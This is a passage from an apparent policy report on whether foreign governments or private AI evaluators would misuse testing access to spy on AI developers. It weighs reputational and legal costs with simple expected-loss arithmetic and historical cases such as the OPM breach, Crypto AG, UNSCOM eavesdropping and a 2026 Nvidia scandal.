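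Brewster also complains that theorists have no independent way to measure reputational costs, so they can explain any outcome by assuming a suitable number. The same criticism applies to L, because if a state spies, they can always say that L must have been too low.

Mercer goes further in *Reputation and International Politics*, which its publisher summarizes as showing that a nation's reputation is "not worth fighting for". Writing about the reputation for standing firm in a crisis, he argues that governments tend to attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character and conduct they welcome to its circumstances. If this also holds for espionage, officials would assume that a rival that refrained from spying had lacked the opportunity, so the rival would get little credit and have no good reputation to protect.

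The idea that a state has separate reputations in different areas seems the most useful of these ideas for AI developers. A developer deciding whether to admit a foreign government's tester will care what that government has done with similar access, and has much less reason to care whether it keeps unrelated agreements such as fishing treaties.

### What exposure has cost in practice

Taylor rated how badly each of the 174 exposures he studied damaged relations between the two countries. He rated none as catastrophic, 10 as critical (major damage lasting years) and 16 as significant (moderate damage typically lasting months). The other 148, or 85%, did minor or negligible harm. Traditional spying through human sources was the safest, with minor or negligible consequences in more than 98% of cases.

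The study covers only cases that became public. Most of the cases governments kept secret probably did little harm, so the study may well overstate the average harm. But it measures only relations between the spying state and its target, so it would miss a third country that quietly stopped inviting the spying state's experts. Its ratings also combine retaliation with loss of trust, and they depend on Taylor's judgment.

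Most of the cases that seriously damaged a state's reputation were unlike the theft of an AI model. Of the 26 critical and significant cases, 17 involved violence, destruction or the private communications of foreign leaders. Taylor also counts the breach of other social norms as an aggravating feature, for example when spies assume the identities of dead or disabled children. Posing as a safety inspector might provoke a similar reaction, but his cases don't show whether it would.

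The victim's relationship to the spying state also matters. Serious consequences followed 18.9% of exposures among allies and friends, 12.5% among adversaries and 6.4% where the target was neutral. These figures contradict the study's summary, according to which spying on adversaries did less damage than spying on neutrals. The result for allies is what one would expect if the damage depends on surprise and the value of the relationship.

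Denial was associated with worse outcomes. The accused state denied the operation in 68% of the serious cases and 41% of the others. The Belfer Center study treats denial as a dangerous strategy, but governments may be more likely to deny an assassination than routine spying.

Public opinion shows the same gap between disapproval and consequences. In a column edited by Dempsey (2014), Cornelius Adebahr of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reported that nine in ten Germans, about four in five French and Japanese people and two in three Britons disapproved of American spying on their leaders or citizens. Yet the public in most countries surveyed that year still viewed the United States favourably, according to the Pew Research Center's *Global Opposition to U.S. Surveillance and Drones* (2014). The survey covered nearly 50,000 people in 44 countries, and the United States remained far more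 popular than China, according to *U.S. reputation survives spying revelations, poll finds* (Pennington, 2014). General goodwill is a crude measure, however, because a person can like America and still want her own government to keep American officials away from a computer system.

Voters may not punish their own government for spying either. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Intelligence Coup of the Century* reports that Americans were more willing to spy on countries they saw as threats than on allies, but half favoured spying on Mexico, 44% on Israel and 40% on South Korea.

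Experiments on a related kind of covert operation suggest that the targeted country's public may be divided in its reaction. Tomz and Weeks tested how Americans respond to revelations of foreign interference in their elections, and found that even modest interference divided them along party lines. Stealing from an AI company doesn't favour a party in the same way, so the division might be weaker. But a government will find it harder to punish a spying state if half its voters think the accusation serves the other side.

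### The stolen personnel records

In a breach discovered in 2015, hackers stole background-investigation files on millions of people from the US government's personnel office. The files included forms on which applicants for security clearances list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use. A foreign intelligence service could use this information to identify American officials and find ones it might recruit or blackmail.

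The theft of files from the US Office of Personnel Management met most of the conditions for damage to China's reputation. The victims detected it, though only after the intruders had been inside for months. American officials suspected China, which denied responsibility, and millions of people had a personal reason to care. But the spying came as no surprise, and people learned more from it about American security than about Chinese behaviour. Michael Hayden, the former CIA head, called the theft "honorable espionage work" and said that the shame belonged to the United States for failing to protect the files. The head of the personnel office resigned.

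The theft did China some harm, but it is hard to say how much because the two governments were already quarrelling over commercial hacking. The Belfer Center study includes the theft among its 16 significant cases, partly because of its scale. The understanding that Obama and Xi announced later that year did not forbid this kind of spying. China may have considered even several months of bad relations acceptable in exchange for files that could stay useful for decades.

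Reputational damage may build up over many exposures, even when each one does little harm by itself. Taylor notes that Washington reacted mildly to Chinese espionage for about three decades and more forcefully from 2014. He suggests that the accumulated cases may have soured American officials, companies and voters on China, although the wider rivalry between the two countries could also explain the change.

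### The bugged cabinet offices

Timor-Leste, a small country north of Australia, alleges that Australian intelligence officers planted listening devices in its cabinet offices in 2004 under cover of an Australian aid project to renovate the building. At the time, the two governments were negotiating over oil and gas in the sea between them. Australia has never confirmed the operation. The resulting treaty, signed in 2006, divided the revenue from the Greater Sunrise gas fields equally and put off settling the maritime border for 50 years.

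The allegation came from a former Australian intelligence officer known publicly as Witness K. In 2013 Timor-Leste began arbitration to have the treaty declared invalid, arguing that Australia had not negotiated in good faith. That December Australian security officers searched the Canberra office of Timor-Leste's lawyer, Bernard Collaery, and seized documents. Timor-Leste went to the International Court of Justice, which in March 2014 ordered Australia to keep the documents sealed for the time being and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Australia returned the documents in 2015. It later prosecuted Witness K, who pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence in 2021, and Collaery, whose case the government dropped in 2022.

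Timor-Leste ended the 2006 treaty in 2017. Timor-Leste and Australia agreed on a permanent border in March 2018, with the help of a conciliation commission under the law of the sea. The new treaty gives Timor-Leste 70% of the government revenue from Greater Sunrise if the gas goes to Timor-Leste by pipeline, and 80% if it goes to Australia.

The Belfer Center study counts this among its ten critical cases, although nobody was hurt and Taylor didn't class the operation as especially egregious. Timor-Leste had considered Australia a friend, and it could withhold its consent to the treaty. It could also turn to courts and arbitrators, which a developer that caught a foreign tester spying might not be able to do.

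Much of what Australia lost was not strictly reputational. Timor-Leste used the alleged bugging as a legal argument against a treaty it already disliked, and the law of the sea gave it a strong claim to a better border anyway. Nobody can say how much of the rise in Timor-Leste's share from 50% to at least 70% was due to the bugging. Other governments turning away Australian aid workers would be stronger evidence of lost trust, but examples are hard to find.

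The reputational damage also came late. The arbitration came nine years after the alleged operation, and the Australian government in office in 2004 had lost power in 2007. Ministers who cared only about their own time in office would have had little reason to refuse the operation, even if they had foreseen everything that followed.

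## How the costs differ for private firms

Suppose a private testing company and a foreign government's testing institute each examine an unreleased model, under contracts that allow them to use the results only for a safety assessment. Both pass the results to an intelligence service, and the developer finds out. They have misused their access in the same way, but the company could be bankrupt within a year, while the government would probably face angry complaints and not be invited back.

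### What a firm can lose

The Australian branch of the accounting firm PwC lost a fifth of its business after one of its partners misused confidential government information. Between 2013 and 2016 he advised the Australian Treasury, under confidentiality agreements, on new laws against tax avoidance. He shared the plans with colleagues, who used them to seek business from the multinational companies that the laws targeted. In May 2023 the Australian Senate published the firm's internal emails. The chief executive stepped down that month, and by July the firm had agreed to sell its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

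The Australian government could drop PwC because other consultants were ready to do the work. Timor-Leste had to keep dealing with Australia after accusing it of bugging Timorese cabinet offices, because the two countries shared a seabed. Similarly, an AI developer can replace a private evaluator more easily than it can stop dealing with a government whose market it sells to and whose regulators it must obey.

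Courts also treat firms and states differently, as two American lawsuits over spyware show. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by a man in Maryland who said that Ethiopia's government had infected his computer. US law gives foreign states immunity from most lawsuits, and the court held that the exception for wrongful injuries did not apply because part of the operation had taken place abroad. In the other case, the messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, over attacks on about 1,400 users, but did not sue the governments that used the spyware. NSO also claimed immunity, but the courts rejected the claim because it is a private company. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later cut the award to roughly $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting the service.

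In 2022 an English court let a dissident sue Saudi Arabia over spyware under an exception to state immunity for personal injury, but that exception would not help a company that had a file stolen. A developer would do better with a clause in the testing contract in which the government waives its immunity and accepts arbitration. The developer might still struggle to collect any award, because separate rules protect most government property abroad.

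A firm that depends on trust may collapse before it can finish defending itself. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees when a jury convicted it in June 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. It stopped auditing public companies that August and had lost most of its business by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

| Consequence of exposure | Private evaluator | State |
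| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers leave | Developers can hire a competitor | Developers may still need its market and its regulators' approval |
| Investors react | Shares fall and lenders charge more | It has no shareholders |
| Victims sue | Courts can award damages and order it to hand over records | Immunity blocks most claims |
| Licensors and insurers react | It may lose the licence or cover it needs to work | It usually needs neither |
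| Ruin | It can go bankrupt | A government may fall, but the state remains |

### Putting numbers on the difference

In the earlier example of the deterrence condition, a state took a secret worth 100 (V) because it expected to lose only 30 (p × q × L, or 0.3 × 0.5 × 200) by doing so.

For a private evaluator, suppose p is still 0.3, q is 0.9, L is 50 and V is 5. The evaluator expects to lose 13.5 for a gain of 5, so it holds back. L covers only lost business, and any fines or damages would add to the loss.

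The chance of detection, p, is the same as for a state because a leaked test result is equally hard to notice whoever leaks it. The chance of attribution, q, is higher because the developer knows which staff had accounts and a court can order the firm to produce its emails. The value of the secret, V, is much lower because an evaluator has no army or national industry to use it. The amount a firm stands to lose, L, is also lower, but it is ten times V, compared with twice V for a state.

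The ratio of L to V matters more than attribution. If q fell back to 0.5, the evaluator would still expect to lose 7.5 and would hold back. But if L were only twice V, as it was for the state, L would be 10. The expected loss would then be 2.7 even with a q of 0.9, and the evaluator would take the secret.

Fear of losing business can deter a firm only so far, because the firm cannot lose more than it is worth. If this evaluator is worth 50 in total, its expected loss at these odds can't exceed 13.5, however angry its victims are, so it would still take a secret worth 15. Small evaluators are the easiest to ruin, but because they have the least to lose, they may also be the cheapest to buy.

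### The Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. They showed that the NSA obtained users' data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other American companies under secret legal orders. Newspapers later reported that it had also tapped the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres without telling the companies. The companies, unlike PwC, had therefore not misused anyone's access. Their foreign customers could still stop buying from them, but had no business with the NSA to withdraw.

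The diplomatic consequences for the United States were mostly temporary. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, called off a state visit planned for October 2013 but came to Washington in June 2015. Brazil and Germany sponsored a United Nations resolution on digital privacy. Chancellor Angela Merkel complained to President Obama when she learned that the NSA had apparently monitored her phone. In July 2014, after two further cases of suspected American spying, Germany told the CIA's chief in Berlin to leave. But Germany kept sharing intelligence with the United States, and talks on a transatlantic trade agreement opened on schedule a month after the first leaks.

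Analysts expected American technology companies to suffer far more. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that American cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. It assumed they would lose 10% to 20% of the foreign market, and drew on a survey in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. The research firm Forrester thought losses across the wider industry could reach $180 billion by 2016.

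Measured losses are much harder to find. In 2015 Forrester cut its estimate to about $47 billion, still based largely on buyer surveys. The think tank said the same year that losses would probably far exceed $35 billion, without offering a new calculation. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $7.9 billion in 2015. It might have grown faster without the leaks, but customers did not leave in the numbers the higher forecasts implied.

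Some individual losses are easier to identify, although even these had mixed causes. The network equipment maker Cisco reported that orders in the quarter to October 2013 fell by 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia, but its chief executive mostly blamed weak demand across emerging markets. Germany's interior ministry ended a contract with the phone company Verizon in 2014, citing the surveillance. Boeing lost a Brazilian fighter aircraft order worth about $4.5 billion to the Swedish company Saab. An unnamed Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA had ruined the American bid, but Saab's aircraft was also cheaper.

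The clearest legal penalty also fell on companies. In October 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down Safe Harbor, an arrangement that more than 4,000 companies used to move personal data to the United States. The court found that Safe Harbor did not protect Europeans from American surveillance. The companies had to find another legal basis for their transfers until a replacement took effect the following year.

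The Snowden disclosures support the view that exposure hurts firms more readily than states, but they also show that customers without a good substitute mostly stay. A private evaluator would be easier to replace than the American cloud companies, which had few rivals of comparable size.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, bought it in 1970 for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. They had the company sell machines whose codes they could break. More than 120 countries bought its products over the years, including Iran, India and Pakistan.

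The customers had warnings. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, and held him for nine months. He apparently knew nothing of the arrangement. The company paid about $1 million for his release, then dismissed him, and he took his suspicions to the press. According to a CIA history that the Washington Post obtained, several governments cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying. The BND sold its share to the CIA in the early 1990s because it feared exposure. The CIA kept its stake until 2018, when it sold off the company's assets.

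In February 2020 the Washington Post and its German and Swiss partners revealed the whole arrangement. By then the operation was over, and no government is known to have imposed a serious penalty on the United States or Germany. The disclosure instead hurt a company that had bought Crypto's name and international business and said it had known nothing about the CIA's involvement. The Swiss government suspended the company's export licence, and the company announced mass layoffs later that year.

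The risk of ruin deters a firm only if the people who control it want it to survive. The CIA did not need Crypto AG to last, so that risk did little to deter the agency. A developer checking an evaluator's staff and computers would not have discovered this kind of arrangement, since most of Crypto AG's own employees did not know who owned it.

### Nvidia's losses

Nvidia supplies the chips that developers use to train AI models, but is not itself a frontier developer. In November 2026 it suffered heavily from an alleged spying operation against it.

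Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of two affairs, one of them with Alice Huang (no relation), a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was a large customer for Nvidia's chips. US officials suspect that she worked with Chinese intelligence, but this is unproven and China denies it. Singapore has not investigated her for espionage, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Says He Never Received a 'Defensive Intelligence Briefing'* (2026), and Jensen Huang told Congress that he did not believe he had shared anything confidential with her. The board reinstated him 11 days after he left. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that President Trump had lobbied for his return, though Jensen Huang denies that this put pressure on the board.

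Press accounts of the fall in Nvidia's market value range from under $500 billion to over $2.5 trillion because they start and stop counting on different days. Closing prices allow a fairer comparison:

| Date | Closing price | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 November | $173.73 | Last close before the resignation |
| 12 November | $166.19 | Resignation |
| 20 November | $125.53 | Wider sell-off of technology shares |
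| 23 November | $165.05 | Reinstatement |

The first price is from Mint's *How much is Jensen Huang's value in the market*, the second from ITWeb's *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket*, and the last two from Qazinform's *Nvidia makes Wall Street history as Jensen Huang’s returns*. Nvidia has about 24 billion shares, so its market value fell by about $1.16 trillion, or 28%, between 11 and 20 November, a little more than the $1.04 trillion Mint reports. It regained about $950 billion on 23 November, and the shares finished that day 5% below their price before the resignation.

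The largest figure, from The Irish Times' *Nvidia shares jump more than 30% on reinstatement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is measured from the October peak, before the revelations. Another widely reported figure, a loss of up to $601 billion on the day of the resignation, was measured at the low point of early trading. The loss was about $180 billion by the close.

The affair did not cause all of the decline. About $480 billion of it came on 20 November. That day investors were selling technology shares generally, and Reuters had reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Nvidia's accounts, according to Nairametrics' *Nvidia market value jumps nearly $1 trillion as Huang returns as CEO* (2026). Huang's return did not cause all of the rebound either, since shares in the memory-chip maker Micron rose 19% the same day.

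Investors also seem to have worried more about losing Huang than about spies. If they had mainly feared that he had exposed the company's secrets, his departure should have reassured them. CBS News' *Nvidia on track to lose more than $700 billion in value* reports that the stock fell 9.6% over the two trading days after he admitted to the relationship with Alice Huang. That fall is probably the best measure of what the revelations themselves cost, though even it reflects both fear of espionage and fear that he would have to leave.

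Other costs will last longer. The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Slips To 13th Position On Forbes Rich List* reports a shareholder class action and gains of more than 4% for the rival chipmakers AMD and Broadcom on the day Huang resigned. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia market value sinks below US$4 trillion after CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, at least seven Wall Street firms downgraded Nvidia's shares, and the price of insuring its debt against default came close to a record. Nvidia has set up a board committee on national security and is looking for a chief compliance officer. Hong's *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (2026) also lists investigations by the FBI, California's attorney general and congressional committees.

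### What it cost China

China has faced far milder consequences, if any. Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen a week after the resignation and saw no point in asking him to stop spying on Americans. "We spy on China. They spy on us," he told Fox News, according to Hindustan Times' *'We spy on China, they spy on us'*. He also said that he did not know whether Alice Huang was a spy. The Business Times' *Nvidia fallout puts trade truce to the test as Xi welcomes Trump* (2026) reports that the two countries exchange about $500 billion of goods and services a year and that their trade truce was due for renewal in January. A quarrel over espionage could have damaged these other dealings with Xi.

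The closest thing to a penalty was a US export rule, issued on 16 November, that makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. A Washington think tank had forecast that such rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, so strict enforcement could hurt those companies. But *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) links the rule to a separate complaint, based on reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling. The scandal helped supporters of tighter controls, but nobody can say whether the US would have issued the rule that month without it.

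China may even have gained. Huang is a leading advocate of selling advanced chips to China, and former CIA official Dennis Wilder called Trump's support for Huang a "huge victory" for Beijing, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

### Firms as fronts

A state can avoid some of the consequences of exposure by having a firm do the spying. In September MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that a Chinese research institute was paying for British academic work on AI and passing it to China's main spy agency. More than 100 academics may have helped without knowing it, according to Mint.

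The earlier numbers show why a state might prefer this. If the state spies for itself, it gains a secret worth 100 and expects to lose 30, which leaves 70. Suppose it pays the private evaluator 20 instead, and the evaluator's involvement cuts the chance of anyone blaming the state from 0.5 to 0.1. The state's expected loss falls to 6, so it gains 74 after the payment. The evaluator receives 20 and expects to lose 13.5, so it gains 6.5.

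A government can also threaten a firm that refuses. If the penalty for refusing is 10, a reward of only 3.5 makes spying worthwhile for the evaluator. Some people believe they have no choice. Liren Lai pleaded guilty in an American case about an effort to recruit US Navy staff for China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). According to Mint, his lawyers wrote that a person in his position "is not free to tell the MSS no".

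Using a private firm as a front has drawbacks for the state, since more people know the secret and the firm may reveal who paid it if it is investigated. Exposure can also make people distrust innocent companies from the same country, which the state may want to protect. Even so, the possibility of fronts seriously weakens the case for trusting private firms, because courts and customers can punish the firm but can't easily punish the government that hired it.

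### Firms that are too important to punish

Some firms have no good substitute either. After Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, the market strategist Steve Sosnick said Huang had been "too big to be fired" (Onmanorama, *Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia chief executive, igniting tech surge*, 2026). In 2018 the United States banned ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from buying American components because it had violated sanctions, and ZTE came close to bankruptcy. Trump then worked with Xi to lift the ban. Frankel's *Speak Loudly, Carry a Small Stick* argues that Trump treated the ban as a bargaining chip. An ordinary evaluator could not count on its government to negotiate on its behalf, as ZTE's could.

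Accounting is a closer cautionary example for AI testing. Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large firms able to audit the biggest companies. In 2005, prosecutors found that one of them, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters. They accepted a $456 million settlement instead of putting the firm on trial, partly because they feared leaving only three. Few organisations can test a frontier model in depth today. If developers came to depend on one or two of them, L would fall for those evaluators, because developers would hesitate to drop them.

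### States with a lot to lose

A small state that depends on foreign technology is in a position more like a firm's. The United Arab Emirates needs American chips for its AI plans, and American officials worried that G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the country's national security adviser, might pass technology to China. G42 sold its holdings in Chinese companies and said it would remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. The prospect of losing access to American technology was enough to make G42 make these changes, without proof of any spying.

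Dependent states can also lose access because of what happens on their territory. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the November export rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the United States thinks smugglers are likely to divert them. A larger country could retaliate or bargain harder. Most governments have much less freedom in dealing with China itself, because cutting it off would harm them too much.

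Britain is in between. Its AI Security Institute tests American models largely because the companies let it, and one confirmed case of passing results to British intelligence without permission could end that access. Britain would struggle to get the same information elsewhere. The institute therefore has a good reason not to share results without permission, but an intelligence service that wanted one particular secret might still decide it was worth losing the access.

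### Are private evaluators safer?

A private evaluator is less likely than a large state to start spying for its own benefit. It has little use for most of what it sees, developers can identify and sue it, and one proven breach could ruin it. But it may be no safer if a government pays for its help, threatens it or secretly owns it. It may also have weaker security than a government institute, so a state could break into its systems without anyone there knowing.

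Developers can make the private option safer. They should ask who owns and funds an evaluator, including any owners behind a holding company, because Crypto AG's customers never got an honest answer about who owned it. They can give each evaluator only what its test needs, which lowers V for a state that might try to buy the evaluator. They can also use several evaluators, so that they can drop one without stopping a release.

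A financial bond would raise the limit on what a small firm can lose. If the evaluator's backers posted a bond of 50, to be forfeited for a proven breach, its expected loss would rise from 13.5 to 27, which would outweigh an offer of 20. A government that valued the secret at 100 could still offer 40, so a bond works best when the evaluator never sees anything that valuable.

None of this fully controls the individual tester. A firm may have good reason to protect its reputation while one of its employees, perhaps in debt or about to leave, has a reason to sell what he knows, because he would keep the payment and his colleagues would bear most of the loss.

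## Professional norms of inspectors, evaluators and intelligence officers

A professional norm is a standard that members of an occupation enforce on each other. Doctors, for example, may shun or strike off a colleague who reveals what patients have told him. Such a norm could restrain a state because the state needs people to spy on an AI developer from inside. The operation may fail if the people with access refuse to pass on what they see, object to a superior or report the request. A norm can also influence a tester who doesn't care whether his firm survives.

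### Who is able to refuse

A professional ethics rule once changed how the US military used psychologists. After the attacks of September 2001, the military used psychologists and psychiatrists to advise interrogators. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association told its members not to take part in interrogations, and the Pentagon turned to psychologists, whose association still allowed them to participate. In 2015 an outside investigation found that American Psychological Association officials had worked with the Pentagon to keep the association's ethics rules loose. The association then banned its members from taking part in national security interrogations, and within months the military had sharply cut its use of psychologists at the Guantánamo Bay prison.

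Psychologists could do this because their profession existed independently of the military. They had their own identity and training, and could find other work if the military dismissed them. The ban also gave some protection to anyone who refused, since they could point to a written rule. But the ban took more than a decade, and when psychiatrists had refused earlier, the Pentagon just turned to another profession.

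An intelligence officer under orders has almost none of these advantages. His service trained him and pays him, the law forbids him to discuss his work with outsiders, and his colleagues admire him for getting information. Some officers have still objected. Senior CIA staff resisted Stansfield Turner's wish to spy for American business. In 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at the British eavesdropping agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help spying on United Nations delegations before the Iraq war. She lost her job, and prosecutors charged her but later dropped the case. In 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, the Israeli equivalent of GCHQ, publicly refused to take part in surveillance of Palestinians. The army dismissed them, but as reservists they had civilian careers.

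Such objections are rare, and these officers objected to the target or the purpose, not to the misuse of an inspector's or tester's position. A norm protecting AI developers would therefore have to bind mainly the inspectors and testers. That is difficult when an intelligence service supplies them, as happened in Iraq in the 1990s.

### American eavesdropping in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. National governments lent it most of its staff and kept paying them. American intelligence eavesdropped on Iraq through UNSCOM in two operations, and UNSCOM's leaders knew about only one.

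UN inspectors in Iraq had agreed to use radio scanners because Iraq's special security forces used coded radio traffic when they hid weapons. Time reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israeli intelligence to provide the scanners, and that inspectors at first carried them in backpacks. But the same forces also protected Saddam Hussein. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States passed on the intercepted material about weapons and kept the rest, which reportedly helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. American officials replied that UN resolutions had called for intelligence support, and that Iraq was to blame for giving the same forces both jobs.

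The other operation had nothing to do with disarmament. In March 1996 UNSCOM began sending pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the American technicians who built and maintained the stations were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside them to intercept microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Those signals travel from hilltop to hilltop in narrow beams that aircraft and satellites struggle to pick up. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, about the operation so that headquarters staff would not interfere, but did not tell either of the chairmen he served, Rolf Ekeus of Sweden and Richard Butler of Australia. Duelfer did not return the newspaper's calls.

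Colonel James Moore, a US Air Force officer who directed UNSCOM's operations, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge of the relay system, who disclosed very little about his team's work. The US government eventually recalled Moore. He may not have known about the antennas, and the government may have had reasons other than these clashes, but a government can withdraw an inspector it has lent. The engineer and his technicians were even less likely to uphold an inspector's norms, since they were inspectors only in name.

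American officials told Gellman they had considered the risk of discrediting an international arms control system, but went ahead with the operation because they thought the stakes were high and discovery unlikely. But several people came close to discovering it. UNSCOM staff noticed bursts of radio transmission when American U-2 spy planes flew over, but couldn't identify the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted signals and guessed that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters there. Britain intercepted his message and asked the NSA for an explanation in 1997, but didn't get one.

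The scanners became public first, in January 1999, when The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported, citing sources in the office of the UN secretary-general, that the United States had gained intelligence on Saddam's security forces through UNSCOM. Officials soon confirmed it (Lippman and Gellman, 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*). Gellman's account of the antennas followed in March and relied on unnamed government employees and classified documents. Ekeus doubted it because Iraqi technicians had regularly taken the relay stations apart and would have found anything odd. A White House spokesman told CBS News that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM. But spokesmen for four parts of the government declined to repeat an earlier denial that American agents had worked under UN cover, which makes Gellman's account more believable.

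Iraq had already stopped the inspections in 1998, before the disclosures, and the staff had left Baghdad before the December air strikes. But the disclosures gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing accusation that UNSCOM was spying for the United States. Butler, who had spent much of his career in arms control, told associates that if the report was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

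### Inspectors with one employer

A UN panel recommended in March 1999 that UNSCOM use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. That December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. His plan made most of the staff UN employees (United Nations, 2000). Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, they could not seek or accept instructions from any government, and governments promised not to influence them. Even specialists called up for a single inspection would get UN contracts. Blix could accept experts paid by governments only in special circumstances, and had to approve each one himself. He also abolished the post of deputy chairman, which an American had always held (Los Angeles Times, 2000).

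Blix wanted intelligence from governments, since defectors go to them rather than to inspectors, but he would give nothing in return. In *Anticipating Inspections*, an interview in Arms Control Today, he said that only he and one specialist would see all the incoming intelligence, and that he would "throw them out" if he found any of his staff working for another agency. He conceded that he might have to tell intelligence services what he was interested in, which would reveal something about the inspections.

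These changes corrected the weakness in Moore's position, because no government could recall a UN employee, but they could not guarantee that an employee wasn't also secretly working for someone else. UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for only about four months before the American invasion of March 2003, too short a time to show how well its rules worked.

### Confidentiality rules and Iran's accusations

Permanent inspectorates have similar rules. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, forbids staff to take instructions from outside the agency. Staff also may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work, a duty quoted in a 2021 IAEA circular.

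The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants, has more detailed rules for its inspectors, set out in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. They may not share what they learn about a member country with any state, organisation or person outside the secretariat. They may request only the information they need and may not record unrelated information they come across. They sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The OPCW has procedures for investigating breaches and a commission to settle disputes about confidentiality. Both inspectorates let a country reject individual inspectors, including those it suspects of spying.

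The existence of such rules doesn't prove that everyone follows them. In June 2025 Iran's intelligence ministry said it had obtained secret Israeli documents. Iranian media published some of them and said they showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. On 13 June Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several scientists. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors left in early July. An Iranian member of parliament later claimed that inspectors had carried spy chips in their shoes. The agency has rejected accusations that it spies.

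Nobody outside Iran has publicly confirmed that the documents are genuine, and Israel had other ways to learn the names. A 2007 UN sanctions list had named Fereydoun Abbasi, one of the scientists Israel killed, and Israeli agents had stolen much of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. In an earlier complaint, reported by Iran's state news agency, a spokesman claimed that certain countries were behind the release of secret Iranian information at the IAEA (IRNA, 2021). The IAEA sends its confidential reports to member governments, which often leak them, so a leak is poor evidence against an inspector.

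After Iraq, governments had reason to take such accusations seriously. A developer that discovered a foreign government had its secrets would have the same difficulty identifying the source. It might suspect its evaluators when an employee was responsible, or the reverse.

### Vaccinators and emergency teams

Intelligence services have agreed to leave a few occupations alone, usually after a scandal. In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the town, hoping to get DNA from bin Laden's family. The campaign apparently failed to get any. The Guardian revealed the ruse that July, two months after American forces killed bin Laden.

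The Pakistani Taliban used the story to discredit vaccination, and one commander banned polio vaccination in North Waziristan until the United States stopped its drone strikes. Gunmen murdered many polio workers in the following years. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, 2022) compared children born before and after the disclosure, in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. For each standard deviation of extra support (a measure of how much districts typically differ), vaccination rates fell by a further 12% to 20%. This estimate combines the effects of the ruse and the Taliban's propaganda. It leaves out any fall that was the same in every district, so the total harm may have been greater.

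The deans of several American public health schools protested to President Obama. In May 2014 his counterterrorism adviser, Lisa Monaco, replied that the CIA would make no operational use of vaccination programmes, their workers or genetic material collected through the programmes. The agency's director had given the order in August 2013. The pledge doesn't cover other doctors or aid workers, and outsiders can't check whether the CIA has kept it.

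The United States has other rules of this kind. The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, permanently bars anyone who has worked for the CIA. In 1996 Congress banned intelligence agencies from using American journalists as agents, but let the president or the CIA's director waive the ban.

Computer emergency response teams are the closest precedent for AI evaluators. These teams help organisations recover from cyberattacks, so victims give them access to compromised systems and tell them about weaknesses. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the UN that states should not harm another state's authorised teams or use their own teams for "malicious international activity". The UN General Assembly endorsed the norm, which is voluntary. The experts did not define "malicious", so a government that considers espionage lawful could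 argue that it isn't malicious.

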